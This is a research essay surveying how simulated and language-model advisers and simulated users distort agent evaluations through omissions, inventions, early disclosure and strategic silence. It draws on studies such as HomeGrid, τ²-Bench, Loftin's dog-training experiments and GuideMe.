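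Xi and colleagues did test bad advice. At every step, they gave the agent trained on varied feedback of both kinds a redundant, irrelevant or misleading sentence, such as one that named the wrong object. The agent performed about as well as the one trained without language. They present this as evidence of robustness, which is fair, since the agent could have done much worse. But the bad advice also removed most of the benefit of having learned from language. The test didn't cover an adviser who is usually right and sometimes wrong, as a person would be.

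Li and colleagues tried intermediate error rates in a movie-recommendation task from LLF-Bench. They replaced some of the requirements named in the feedback with false ones, such as the wrong decade. Their own method checks a named requirement against further feedback before accepting it. Its success rate fell from 90% with no false requirements to 74% when a fifth were false and 60% when half were. The best method that accepted requirements without checking them fell from 23% to 8%. Their method stayed ahead, but a test with perfect feedback would have overstated its success rate by 30 points for users who are wrong half the time. The test was still lenient, because the signal the method used for checking remained accurate.

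An adviser's knowledge of the hidden state causes a separate problem. In *GenCoord* (2026), two language-model agents have to divide up a job, and one of them doesn't know how the other can process the material. It proposes a plan, gets structured feedback and revises the plan. The agents succeeded in 87.3% of trials when the feedback was based on the other agent's true situation, but in none when it was based on a different situation. In 403 of those failed trials, they still agreed on a plan and carried it out, competently following advice for the wrong situation. An adviser with access to the true state would never cause this kind of failure, but a human adviser who misjudges what they can't see could.

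Privileged knowledge can also reveal what the agent is supposed to work out for itself. In Messenger, the agent is supposed to identify the characters with the help of the manual, but one of the templates is "Move {optimal direction} to approach the {target name} located at the {target direction}." An agent given this sentence knows where to go without identifying anyone, so its success shows that it can follow directions but not that it has understood the manual.

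### Simulated advisers with human faults

Researchers were adding human faults to simulated feedback years before GPT-4. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a translation system on simulated ratings. Each rating started as an automatic score s between 0 and 1 for how closely a translation matched a reference. They then distorted the scores in three ways:

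- They rounded scores to a few levels, since people often give stars or a thumbs up.
- They added random noise, because different people rate the same translation differently.
- They replaced s with s^ρ to imitate harsh raters (ρ above 1) and generous ones (ρ below 1). At ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008.

The amount of noise is based on human ratings of 7,200 sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation in the model is close to zero at both ends and about 33 points in the middle, so people agree about terrible and excellent translations but not about mediocre ones.

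Training on undistorted simulated ratings improved German-to-English translation by 2.82 points on the automatic measure. Adding as much noise as in the human data shrank the improvement by about 30%. Rounding the ratings did no harm as long as there were at least six levels, and harshness or generosity in raters usually made little difference. Undistorted ratings would therefore have overstated what the system could learn from people, mainly because people disagree. The 30% figure doesn't apply to spoken advice, because it comes from numerical ratings used in training. But researchers could use the same method for spoken advice by measuring how often people give an agent wrong advice and corrupting the templates at the same rate.

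Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list seven ways in which human advisers vary. These are accuracy, availability, delay, how much the advisers know, whether they prefer praise or criticism, what they assume about the agent, and whether their goals drift away from the agent's. A researcher can vary one of these in a simulated adviser and measure the effect on the agent's score, which is very hard to do with people. In their demonstration, Bignold and colleagues varied only accuracy and availability. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* works in a similar way, starting with an adviser that gives optimal advice and then limiting its accuracy, availability and knowledge.

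Bignold and colleagues also adopt three principles for judging a simulated user, originally proposed for spoken dialogue systems. It shouldn't do anything the intended user wouldn't do, it should be able to do everything the user might, and it should sometimes behave unusually, as real people do. Templates based on an expert do badly on all three. They use information a person wouldn't have, leave out most of what a person might say, and never produce a strange or mistaken remark unless somebody adds one. Bignold and colleagues recommend simulated users for early testing but say they don't replace people. They also point out that a simulated user needs an existing solution to the problem. An adviser built on an expert policy can therefore only test agents on tasks researchers can already solve.

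Realistic error rates may depend on the type of advice. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares people who suggested actions to an agent with people who only judged what it had done. Those who suggested actions rated their own advice as more accurate. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that using one error rate for both types of advice could be wrong.

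Another way to get an imperfect adviser is to remove the expert and let the model work out the advice. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms. After each training episode, a small model that can process images, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, used frames from the episode to diagnose what had gone wrong. Its feedback raised the robots' average success by 5.3% to 17% over earlier methods, depending on the set of tasks. But small models of this kind often explained nearly identical episodes differently, and sometimes described things that hadn't happened. *LAGEA* therefore gave the model a list of error types and made it fill in a fixed form, which brought back some of the limits of templates. An adviser like this makes mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to be the ones a person would make. A person watching the same arm might misjudge a distance, but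 probably wouldn't give two different explanations because the picture had changed slightly.

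## What the model merges, drops and adds

Because GPT-4 was free to edit the content of the templates, two agents in HomeGrid could get different advice in the same situation. Researchers can measure these differences if they save the templates and the final message for every step.

### Four operations and two measures

Suppose the two templates at a step are "You have gone to the wrong direction" and "Turn back," each with one item of content. The model can do four things with these items, and may do several at once.

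| Operation | Invented example of what the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Keep | "You went the wrong way. Turn back." |
| Merge | "Turn back, because this is the wrong way." |
| Drop | "Turn back." |
| Drop and add | "Turn back. The bin is next to the fridge." |

Content recall is the fraction of template items that reach the agent. It is 1 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the last two. The added share is the fraction of items in the message that weren't in the templates. It is 0 in the first three rows and 0.5 in the last.

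Either measure can mislead on its own, because an adviser who says very little also invents very little. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, counted errors in texts that models had written from tables and other structured data. They also measured how much of the data each text covered, to check that the models with few errors weren't just leaving things out.

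Additions also need checking against the true state of the environment, which GPT-4 had in its prompt. If the bin is next to the fridge, the addition gives the agent help that the templates left out; otherwise, it misleads the agent. Both cases have the same added share but opposite effects on the score.

Merging doesn't change either measure if every item is kept, but it can still cause problems. Agents trained on fixed sentences had difficulty with GPT-4's mixed ones, so an agent can receive an item it can't use. Merging can also change the meaning slightly, as when GPT-4 joined praise to a location with "but", which made the praise sound like a correction.

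Someone still has to decide whether a reworded message contains an item, and omissions are especially hard to check because there is no text to inspect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026) tested automatic checks on 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair lacking a particular fact. They scored each check by the probability that it rates a summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it, so guessing would score 0.5. Searching for the fact's words scored 0.609, and a model that judges whether one text implies another scored 0.640.

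Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes under a language model. A summary that mentions the fact should become less probable. With several changes per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and when they subtracted that effect from the single-change version, its score fell to around 0.6.

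Templates make it easier to check what the model merged, dropped or added, because researchers know which one or two items to look for. They can also run the adviser again with one item changed. If they change "the fruit is in the kitchen" to "the fruit is in the living room" and the message stays the same, the model either dropped the item or took the location from the true state.

A person should still check a sample of the model's labels. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label whether a doctor's summary stated a sentence from the patient's notes directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Two clinicians agreed with each other at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but GPT-5-mini agreed with them at only 0.45 and 0.41. The "reflected indirectly" label would also be useful for advice, because "head for the fruit" reflects where the fruit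 is without fully stating it.

### How an adviser can tilt a comparison

In an example with ten steps, each step has one hindsight item and one foresight item. The model comments on seven steps and leaves out the hindsight item at four of those.

| | Hindsight items | Foresight items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the templates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lost because the model was silent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
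| Dropped from a message | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reached the agent | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Content recall | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Overall recall was 50%, but it differed by 40 points between the two kinds of advice. The model missed advice either by staying silent at a step or by dropping items when it spoke. It spoke at 70% of steps and relayed 10 of the 14 items (71%) available at those steps, which gives the overall 50% (0.7 × 0.71). Silence lowered recall equally for both kinds of advice, so the whole gap comes from dropped items.

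Now suppose that one agent understands only hindsight and another understands only foresight. If they received the templates directly, each would get usable advice at all ten steps. With this adviser, the first gets it at three steps and the second at seven. If both choose the right action 80% of the time with usable advice and 40% without it, they would tie at 80% with the templates. With the model they score:

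- hindsight agent: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%
- foresight agent: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

The foresight agent wins by 16 points, although both agents use the advice they understand equally well. An adviser who dropped foresight and kept criticism would have reversed the result.

Xi and colleagues tested each HomeGrid agent both with GPT-4's advice and with the kind of advice it received in training.

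| Advice in the training data | Tested with the same kind | Tested with GPT-4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight templates | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.014 |
| Foresight templates | 0.305 | 0.262 | 0.043 |

Switching to GPT-4 cut the foresight agent's lead from 0.045 to 0.016, so the switch seems to have hurt the foresight agent more here. In Messenger, where the agents had learned a new task from 20 episodes, the agent trained on hindsight lost more than the one trained on foresight (0.072 compared with 0.048), although the advice during adaptation also changed.

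These differences may be partly due to chance. We also can't tell from them how much GPT-4 dropped, because the switch changed the wording and frequency of the advice along with its content. Xi and colleagues could have separated these effects by reporting content recall for hindsight and foresight.

### How often models omit and invent things

Nobody appears to have published omission and invention rates for GPT-4's advice to agents. The closest figures come from data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a set of facts into sentences. For *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six specialists checked 100 texts that Llama 3.3 had written from small sets of facts. They found omissions in 6% of the texts and major inventions in 5%. A rule-based program written by GPT-4.1 agents omitted facts equally often but invented nothing.

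Song and colleagues used longer and more varied inputs. GPT-4.1 made 0.12 errors per text when describing things from short lists of properties, 0.76 in weather reports and 1.05 in descriptions of phones. The weather inputs were more than twice as long as the phone inputs, so length explains only part of the difference. Another language model, GPT-5.1, counted the errors, but its ranking of systems agreed closely with human annotators' ranking.

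Summaries lose much more, since they are meant to leave things out. Lin and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Another review found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits and inventions in 42%. Lin and colleagues also used their own method to identify ten likely omissions in each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Per summary, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful.

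Stronger models invent less, but it is less clear that they omit less. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers to questions about research papers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro left out more of what human experts had included than any other model tested, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the least.

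The error rates for short data-to-text tasks are a reasonable guide to how often an adviser will make accidental errors. Two short sentences are even easier to restate than the facts in those tests, so a current model should rarely lose or distort an item by mistake. Rare mistakes still add up over an episode. If 5% of messages contained an invented detail and the errors were independent, about 40% of ten-message episodes would contain at least one. Even zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

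We can't predict from these studies how much an adviser will leave out on purpose. A data-to-text model is supposed to convey all the facts, whereas GPT-4 was allowed to leave facts out. GPT-4's omission rate depends mostly on the prompt and on which facts it rates as important, and could easily be ten times the 6% for Llama 3.3. The clinical figures don't help much, because a summary of a hospital stay, unlike a piece of advice, has to leave out nearly everything.

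The models that answered questions about research papers tended to omit the same information as each other, and this finding probably does carry over to model advisers. If advisers also omit the same information, replacing GPT-4 with another model or averaging over several won't remove the bias, but will make the result look more robust than it is.

### Simulated users who forget things or reveal them too soon

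Audits of simulated users show how a model behaves when it may say only certain things. The model playing the user gets private instructions about who the user is, what they want and what they know, much as the adviser gets templates. A forgotten instruction counts as a drop, and a made-up fact counts as an addition.

For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two annotators read each conversation between a customer-service agent and a simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, and looked for errors by the customer.

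| Type of service | Conversations | With a customer error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In the airline conversations, 15 errors were unsupported references to things like a payment method or an order, and 11 were dropped constraints. One customer, for example, was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for other flights. Most of the errors that made a task impossible were dropped constraints, while the agent could usually recover from an unsupported reference.

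The telecom customers did better because they had a simulated phone to operate and could read its status instead of imagining it. In all eight of their errors, they ended the conversation too early.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, found higher rates using a stricter list of twelve criteria and a language model as the judge. In retail, the standard simulator had error rates of 44.8% for violating a constraint, 18.5% for leaving part of its goal unfinished and 16.1% for inventing something. To reduce these errors, ARGUS keeps the customer's remaining goals in an explicit list, which the model must update with a few fixed commands before it writes a reply. The three rates fell to 21.7%, 10.6% and 11.5%. An adviser could work the same way, with a program tracking which items the agent still needs and the model only putting them into words.

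Making the simulated customer behave better didn't always move the agent's score in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues ran both simulators with six language models. In retail, replacing the standard simulator with ARGUS raised the agent's success rate with all six, by 1.5 to 21.2 points. In the airline tasks, the change ranged from −5.2 to +2.0 points. A customer who forgets a goal makes the agent fail, but one who reveals too much makes the agent's job easier, so fixing both faults can raise or lower the score.

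Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found that the most common fault of simulated customers was giving away too much information. They had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulated customers were told to give a piece of information only when the agent asked for it, but some opened the conversation by giving their name and phone number.

| Fault by the simulated customer | Number of cases | Average change in the agent's success rate |
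|---|---|---|
| Revealing information too early | 480 | −4.3 points |
| Departing from the goal | 134 | −51.5 points |

Someone looking only at success rates would notice the customers who departed from their goal but miss those who revealed information too early. In successful conversations with customers who did the latter, agents made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The test was meant to include gathering information, and these customers had already done some of that for the agent. Altogether, 24.4% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the customer had broken a rule. The figure was between 48% and 61% with the standard simulators that Zheng and colleagues tested, though they used different models and criteria.

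An adviser in HomeGrid could do the same thing by mentioning the pedal while the agent is still crossing the kitchen. This is a true addition when measured step by step, but it looks like perfect recall when measured over the whole episode. Researchers would therefore need to log whether and when each item reaches the agent.

General quality scores for simulators can miss these problems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as removing constraints or moving all the requirements to the start, and then applied sets of measures from four earlier studies. No set detected more than six of the ten faults. Audits by language models also miss faults. In the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu could check mechanically whether the customer had carried out required actions on the phone. The customer hadn't done so in 54 conversations, but 23 of these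 still passed every criterion the judging model applied.

### When disclosure depends on the agent

Early disclosure matters most when the agent is supposed to earn the information. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that provide emotional support. Its simulated user starts with surface facts and talks about feelings only after the agent has reflected them accurately. The user shares the most vulnerable material only after several more good replies, and withdraws a step if the agent judges or lectures.

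Liu and colleagues compared rankings of 12 agents under different simulators. Running the same simulator again moved an agent by at most one place. When they trained a simulator without the labels showing which material the agent had to earn, agents moved by up to three places, with no detectable change in their scores. Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the user instead raised every agent's score by about half a point on the benchmark's scale but moved agents by at most two places. A researcher would need to check both scores and rankings to catch both problems.

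The gate is only partly accurate as a theory of how people open up. In 999 real conversations, people were more likely to reveal deep material after the agent had met the conditions, but meeting more of the conditions didn't reliably predict how deep a person would eventually go. A simulator can follow its disclosure rules perfectly and still reveal more or less than people do.

### What people choose to say

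The audits of simulated customers measure whether a model follows its instructions, but real customers may not behave as those instructions describe either. Many would give their name without being asked, even if they generally volunteer less information than simulated customers do.

The classic evidence on advice to robots comes from experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in the 2000s, in which people trained a simulated robot in a kitchen by giving it numerical rewards. The robot's learning method treated each reward as feedback on what it had just done, but many people also used rewards to encourage what they wanted it to do next. This suggests that people care a lot about guiding the next action, which fits with GPT-4 keeping an instruction and dropping the criticism. It isn't direct evidence about advice given in sentences, because people who can say "press the pedal" don't need to convey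 it through a reward.

People who work with agents on web apps, games and documents spread their requests over a session. In the real sessions that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues studied, users looked at what the agent had produced, then accepted it or asked for changes. Some of their requirements emerged only as they worked. Even in the set of shorter sessions, the median user took seven turns. Users' feedback often mixes hindsight and foresight. For example, "the button is too small" is both a criticism and a request. The feedback is also limited to what the person has noticed, a limit that a planner doesn't have.

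People can be far more selective than any adviser in these experiments. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries clinicians wrote from them. In their summaries, the clinicians directly stated 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The percentages don't carry over to somebody steering a robot, who has a different aim from a doctor summarizing a hospital stay. The method still applies, because it starts from a known list of things a person could have said and records which ones they did say.

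### Human economy or a change in the treatment

A model that drops the hindsight item may be doing what a sensible person would do. "Turn around" already implies that the agent was going the wrong way, so an agent that understands the instruction doesn't need the criticism. On this reading, templates that always deliver both the criticism and the instruction are unnatural, and GPT-4 corrects them.

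The other reading is that the model has changed the experiment without anyone deciding to change it. A researcher who compares agents trained on hindsight and foresight wants to know how well each agent uses advice, but the model has determined how much of each kind they receive. That amount can also depend on the agent. If the model tends to drop praise and keep criticism, an agent that makes more mistakes receives more hindsight, and the agent's score reflects which feedback the model keeps as well as the agent's ability.

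Both readings can be true. Even if a person would drop the same items, the hindsight agent in the ten-step example would still receive less usable advice. Its lower score would then fairly predict how it would do with people, but would be poor evidence that it is worse at using advice. The human-economy reading therefore supports claims about performance with people, provided that people do select this way.

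Recordings of people would settle that last point. Researchers could stop an agent at chosen steps, show a person the same two template items the model receives, and ask what they would tell the agent, if anything. Comparing people's recall of hindsight and foresight with the model's would show whether the model's selection matches theirs. Researchers would need about 95 independent steps from people and as many from the model to distinguish a hindsight recall of 30% from one of 50%, and more if many steps came from the same person or episode. They should also compare steps after mistakes with steps after correct actions, because a model could match people's overall rate while criticizing at different moments. A second group should see only the scene, since seeing a criticism might prompt people to repeat it.

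Researchers could run a cheaper experiment without people by testing the same agents with two versions of the adviser, one that can drop items and one that must convey both items whenever it speaks. Both versions would speak at the same steps. If the agents rank the same way under both, dropping items doesn't matter for that comparison. If the ranking changes, the result depends on which items the model conveys, and only the human recordings can show which version is closer to what people would say.

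## When the model stays silent

GPT-4 could also discard everything in the templates and send the HomeGrid agent nothing. An adviser's silence rate is the share of steps at which it sends nothing. Silence can change the agent's score because the agent gets less help and may also infer something from the silence, for example that its last move was right.

### How often the adviser speaks

In a separate test, Xi and colleagues changed how often agents received feedback, using agents trained on varied feedback of both kinds. At each step, the agent got a sentence with a fixed probability, such as 20% or 40%, and otherwise an empty string. The sentences came from the stored paraphrase pool, not from GPT-4. Performance rose steadily with the frequency of feedback in all four environments.

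A more talkative adviser can therefore raise the score without any change in the agent, and can also change which agent wins. Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of tasks with or without advice, while agent B's success rate rises in a straight line from 40% with no advice to 60% with advice at every step. B scores 44% and loses if the adviser speaks at a fifth of the steps, but scores 56% and wins if the adviser speaks at four-fifths of them.

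Xi and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 stayed silent, so we can't tell where on this scale their main results lie, but the HomeGrid scores allow a rough guess. The agent trained on both kinds of reworded feedback scored 0.472 with sentences from the pool and 0.442 with GPT-4. Without any feedback, it did about as well as the agent trained without language, which scored 0.235, or better. If the score rises in a straight line from 0.235 with no advice to 0.472 with advice at every step, 0.442 corresponds to advice at about 87% of steps, or a silence rate of 13%.

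This guess could be much too high or much too low. GPT-4 also dropped single items and changed the wording, and if that caused some of the loss, it was silent less often than the guess. But silence does little harm when the agent doesn't need help, so an adviser with good timing could have been silent much more often for the same loss.

### What an agent can infer from silence

In the frequency test, sentences went missing at random, so their absence carried no information. An adviser who chooses when to speak is different. Suppose an adviser, the critic, speaks after 90% of mistakes and 10% of right moves, and the agent's last move was equally likely to have been right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the move was right, given silence, is

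0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

| Adviser | Speaks after right moves | Speaks after mistakes | Chance that the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Praiser | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The critic's silence carries about 0.53 bits of information, roughly half as much as a reliable verdict of right or wrong, while the random adviser's silence carries none.

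An agent that has learned from the critic takes silence as approval. If the random adviser stayed silent, the agent would be 90% sure of moves that are right only half the time, and if the praiser did, it would be 90% sure of moves that are wrong nine times out of ten. An agent used to the random adviser ignores the critic's silence, although it could have relied on it.

All three advisers in the table have a silence rate of 50%, so a model can match people's silence rate even if its silence means the opposite of theirs. The rate also depends on the agent. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the critic speaks at 26% of steps and the praiser at 74%, although neither has changed how it responds to either kind of move. Researchers should therefore report separately how often an adviser speaks after right moves and after mistakes.

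The HomeGrid agents probably made little use of such inferences. The agents trained with language received a sentence at every step of the recordings, so they could not learn what silence meant, and an empty string was an unfamiliar input. A language-model agent might well read silence as approval. To find out, researchers could tell it at each silent step that the adviser was away. The agent would get the same help as before but would have no reason to treat silence as a judgment of its actions, so a change in its score would show that it had been treating silence that way.

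### How people use silence

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people teach a virtual dog to chase rats away. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions by whether the participant had responded to more than half of the dog's right moves and to more than half of its wrong ones.

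| Strategy | After right moves | After wrong moves | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

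The two groups differ a lot, probably in large part because of how they were recruited. Some of the 105 volunteers came from online communities of dog trainers, who commonly reward good behavior and ignore the rest. The paid workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, earned a bonus if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Some of them saw the agent as a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this had no clear effect.

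Hardly anyone in either group stayed silent after right moves and spoke up after mistakes. However, in the one example of silence that Xi and colleagues print, GPT-4 stayed silent after a right move, and the hindsight text was praise. One example doesn't show that GPT-4 usually does this, and people who can talk may behave differently from people with two buttons. Still, the assumption that silence means "carry on" needs evidence, and it was usually wrong for the participants in both groups.

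Loftin and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of each session. In the first of the two volunteer studies, trainers kept to one strategy throughout in 84.7% of sessions. The most common change, in 6.9% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began to single out the dog's mistakes once it was mostly right. If so, such a trainer's silence after a mistake would mean something different late in the session than it did earlier.

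An earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), shows what an agent can gain by working out its trainer's habits. It compared two learning programs in the rat-chasing task. SABL treated silence as equally likely after right and wrong moves, so it learned nothing from it. I-SABL estimated the trainer's habits during the session. Where explicit feedback had already made the right action clear, it could check whether the trainer tended to stay silent after right moves or wrong ones, then use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

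I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The trainers in this comparison all came from dog-training forums, and most rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. Silence from such trainers is strong evidence that a move was wrong, so the gain would probably be smaller with people who respond to nearly everything.

### How feedback changes as the agent improves

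People also comment less on behavior they have come to expect. TAMER, a method for learning from human feedback that Knox and Stone published in 2009, assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), the later method COACH assumes that feedback also depends on the agent's current behavior. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average.

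Suppose the right action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. If the agent picks the right action a quarter of the time, it averages 0.25, so the right action has an advantage of 0.75. Once the agent picks it 95% of the time, the advantage is only 0.05, which leaves little to praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the same pattern in people, who become less likely to praise good behavior as it is repeated.

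Trainers can even reverse their verdict on an action. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes trainers who praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticize it once the agent can do better. At some point between the two, they might say nothing.

A trainer who gives less praise over time can mislead a learner that counts silence as a reward of zero. If the trainer rewards the first ten right moves with 1 each and ignores the next thirty, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.25 even though every move was right. The effect may be small in short sessions. In the 2014 study by Loftin and colleagues, a learner that counted silence as zero learned the task perfectly in 19% of sessions, compared with 17% for one that ignored silence.

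Loftin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Knox and others, in which people could reduce their feedback over time but gave more when the learner made mistakes. The trainers gave similar feedback whether or not they believed the agent could learn. This suggests that people's feedback habits don't depend much on whether they think they are teaching, which is useful for tests of agents that have finished training.

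If human advisers behave this way, a weak agent gets more comments from them than a strong one. An adviser that comments at a fixed rate gives both agents the same number of comments, which could make the gap between the agents look larger than it would with human advisers.

### A simulated teacher that skips questions

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, includes a simulated teacher that sometimes refuses to answer. The teacher normally looks at two short clips of the agent's behavior and picks the better one. The "skip" teacher gives no answer if the true reward in both clips is below a threshold:

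max(R₁, R₂) < δ_skip,

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. With a threshold of 5, it would skip a pair of clips worth 2 and 3 but answer if they were worth 2 and 7.

The skip teacher imitates one plausible reason for a person's silence, that neither clip deserves to be chosen. This makes refusals most common when the agent is doing badly. A trainer who tires of praising a good agent goes quiet when the agent is doing well, so the skip teacher captures only part of how people behave. It also knows the true reward, and never refuses because it is bored or couldn't follow the clips.

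Such a rule is useful because researchers can state it in one line and vary it. They could give a model adviser a similar rule, raise the threshold in steps and see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### How well current models time their advice

In HomeGrid, GPT-4 only had to judge whether a comment was worth making. Most of the recent tests of when a model should speak are harder, because the model has to notice events in a video. Their error rates are a poor guide to GPT-4's behavior in HomeGrid, but they are relevant to any adviser that has to watch an agent for itself.

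*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as live coaches for cooking, fitness and other everyday tasks. The model saw the last 60 seconds of video and everything the coach had said so far, and either gave guidance or answered "Silent". Liu and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all test moments. The rates below are instead shares of the moments that called for silence or of those that called for speech.

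| Model | Spoke when it should have been silent | Was silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18% | 67% |

These models are no longer the newest, but the spread between them is wide, so replacing one model adviser with another could greatly change the amount of advice. The reference for when a coach should speak comes from an automated process, not from human behavior. That process generated an instruction at the start of each action and a comment at the end. It produced 47,775 lines for 223.7 hours of video, or about one every 17 seconds, and many people would probably say less.

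The choice of test moments also matters, because a model that rarely gives needed guidance can still score well overall if most moments call for silence. Liu and colleagues checked the models every second on a sample of 100 videos. Gemini 3 Pro made an unnecessary remark at 48.4% of moments, which would be about 29 a minute. Qwen2.5-7B spoke at only about a tenth of the moments that called for guidance, but it scored 91 out of 100 because it was silent at 96% of all moments and silence was nearly always correct.

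An adviser's earlier remarks also affect whether it stays silent later. In the main test, the models saw the reference coach's remarks as their history. When they saw their own remarks instead, GPT-5.2's missed interventions rose from 17.1% to 43.3% of all test moments, and Doubao-Seed-1.8's rose from 6.1% to 50.9%. A timing test on isolated moments could therefore greatly underestimate how often an adviser stays silent over a whole episode.

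*Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (2025) prompted models every five seconds to judge whether a cook had finished a step or made a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models not trained for this task, confirmed 23.1% of steps within a 30-second window around the right moment. Several others tended to answer "yes" too early. Videollm-online caught 98% of mistakes, but only because it raised alarms constantly, about 2% of which were correct.

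*Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya, Mahajan et al., 2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench, a benchmark in which a human coach corrects a cook in real time. According to *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026), the coach waited until the end of the step for only 4% of corrections. In the 2025 benchmark, 91% of corrections come exactly at the end of the step. A model that has learned its timing from the 2025 benchmark would speak later than the coach in Ego-MC-Bench.

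Chen also found that a timer could beat the models on Ego-MC-Bench. Without looking at the video, the timer raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30 seconds. Its F1 score for mistakes, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of mistakes caught, was 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. The timer confirmed no steps at the right time, so it would be a very poor coach, but the comparison shows how much of a timing score can come from elapsed time alone.

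A more recent model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 0.324 on Ego-MC-Bench, better than the published results, but still interrupted too often. On the 2025 benchmark, it raised a false alarm during 52.9% of the steps in which the cook had made no mistake. Frequent checks make this problem worse. In another of Chen's runs, false alarms at 7.3% of checks affected 26.5% of the steps without mistakes.

Training can improve the timing. Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came equally long after the start of a step, but only one called for a remark, so the model could not tell them apart by elapsed time. It raised false alarms in 26% of mistake-free steps, compared with 48% after the same training without the paired moments. To check that the model was using the recording, Chen swapped in other recordings, from the same recipe where possible, and kept the timing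 unchanged. The share of steps the model confirmed on time fell from 41.2% to 13.4%. Researchers could run the same check on a model adviser by showing it a different agent's episode. If it still spoke at the same steps, its timing would depend on the step count rather than on what the agent did.

An alarm can come at the right time and still give bad advice. Chen checked 25 of the trained model's well-timed alarms by hand. Nine described the actual mistake, three described part of it, and thirteen described a different one.

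Asking the model to decide whether to speak before it writes anything also seems to help. *ProACT* (2026) tried this with assistants in group conversations. The assistant replied on 39.3% of the turns examined, and the share of its decisions judged appropriate rose from 65.2% to 89.6%. The assistant stayed silent on some turns labeled as needing a reply, but many of those turns were ambiguous.

Reasoning step by step can make a model worse at judging whether a user needs help. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a model that reasoned this way inferred from a user's several open browser tabs that they might have information overload, and wrongly concluded that they needed help. The same model had judged correctly when it answered directly.

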